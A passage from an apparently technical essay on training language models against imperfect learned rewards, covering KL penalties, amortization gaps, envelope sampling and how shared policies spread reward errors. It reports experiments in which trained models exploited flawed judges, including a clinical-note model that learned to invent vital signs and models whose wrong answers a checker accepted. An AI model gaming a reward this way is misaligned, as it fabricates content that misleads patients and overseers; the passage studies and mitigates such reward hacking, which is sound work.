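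A developer who distrusts the reward can get the same protection more directly by raising β. The partly moved policy π_t is exactly the tilted target for a penalty weight of β/t, so the developer can choose that weight and then match the new target as closely as possible. This applies the same penalty weight to every prompt, whereas the size of an amortization gap depends on how common a prompt is and how its target differs from the others.

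Correcting the reward can work even better. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose collecting true labels for samples from a distribution they call the envelope, which gives extra weight to outputs that training against a plausible reward could make common. In the trivia task, wrong answers made up half of the envelope samples but 3% of the reference model's samples. After 256 labels on reference samples, the tilted policy was still wrong more than 33% of the time, compared with 2.1% after 256 labels on envelope samples.

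They found the same pattern when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes. The judge rewarded completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs. They used eight labeled notes to revise the judge's instructions, then trained the model with DPO. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians as the reference.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score from the reference judge |
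|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, judge revised with ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, judge revised with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained models had the same number of updates and scored higher on completeness, so the better judge removed the harm without weakening optimization. The experimenters trained for 32, 64 and 128 updates, and the table shows the results after 128. With the judge revised using ordinary samples, invented vital signs became more common by the end of the longest training, so stopping earlier would have limited the harm. However, the shortfall from stopping early is an optimization gap rather than an amortization gap. Both experiments show the danger of a wrong target, but neither measures any protection that an amortization gap would provide.

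### Mistakes that sharing reduces or spreads

The calculation with π_t assumes that an imperfect policy moves partway towards the target on every prompt. A shared policy has a different kind of error, because the reward on one prompt affects its answers to other prompts. Whether this helps depends on the errors in the reward.

This example again uses a policy with one logit for all prompts and a reference model that gives answers A and B equal probability. The true reward is β higher for A than for B on every prompt, so the true target has a logit of 1, but the learned reward favors B on some prompts. The table gives the average reverse KL from the true target, first for a policy that matches the learned reward's target on each prompt and then for the best shared policy.

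| Mistake in the learned reward | Separate targets (nats) | Shared policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Favors B by β on 10% of prompts | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| Favors B by 19β on 10% of prompts | 0.131 | 0.462 |
| Favors B by β on every prompt | 0.462 | 0.462 |

In the first row, the prompts with correct rewards outweigh those with mistaken ones, and sharing removes about nine-tenths of the harm. In the second, the mistake is large enough to reverse the shared policy's preference on every prompt, including the 90% where the reward was right. At β = 0.05, a reward for B that is too high by only 1 is enough to do this. When the mistake is the same on every prompt, as with a general preference for long answers, sharing provides no protection.

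In the multiplication experiments of Li and colleagues, described earlier, sharing one policy across problems suppressed wrong answers that the checker accepted on only one problem. At a high learning rate, however, it amplified a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem.

Leaving the gap open is therefore easiest to defend when the reward's mistakes are small and unrelated across prompts, but known faults in reward models, such as preferences for length, agreement or apparent completeness, tend to affect many prompts in the same direction. The case for leaving it open is weakest when a program can check the answer. The proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs, so finding another proof of the same statement cannot exploit an error in the reward, and AlphaProof could use hundreds of TPU-days on a problem without that risk.
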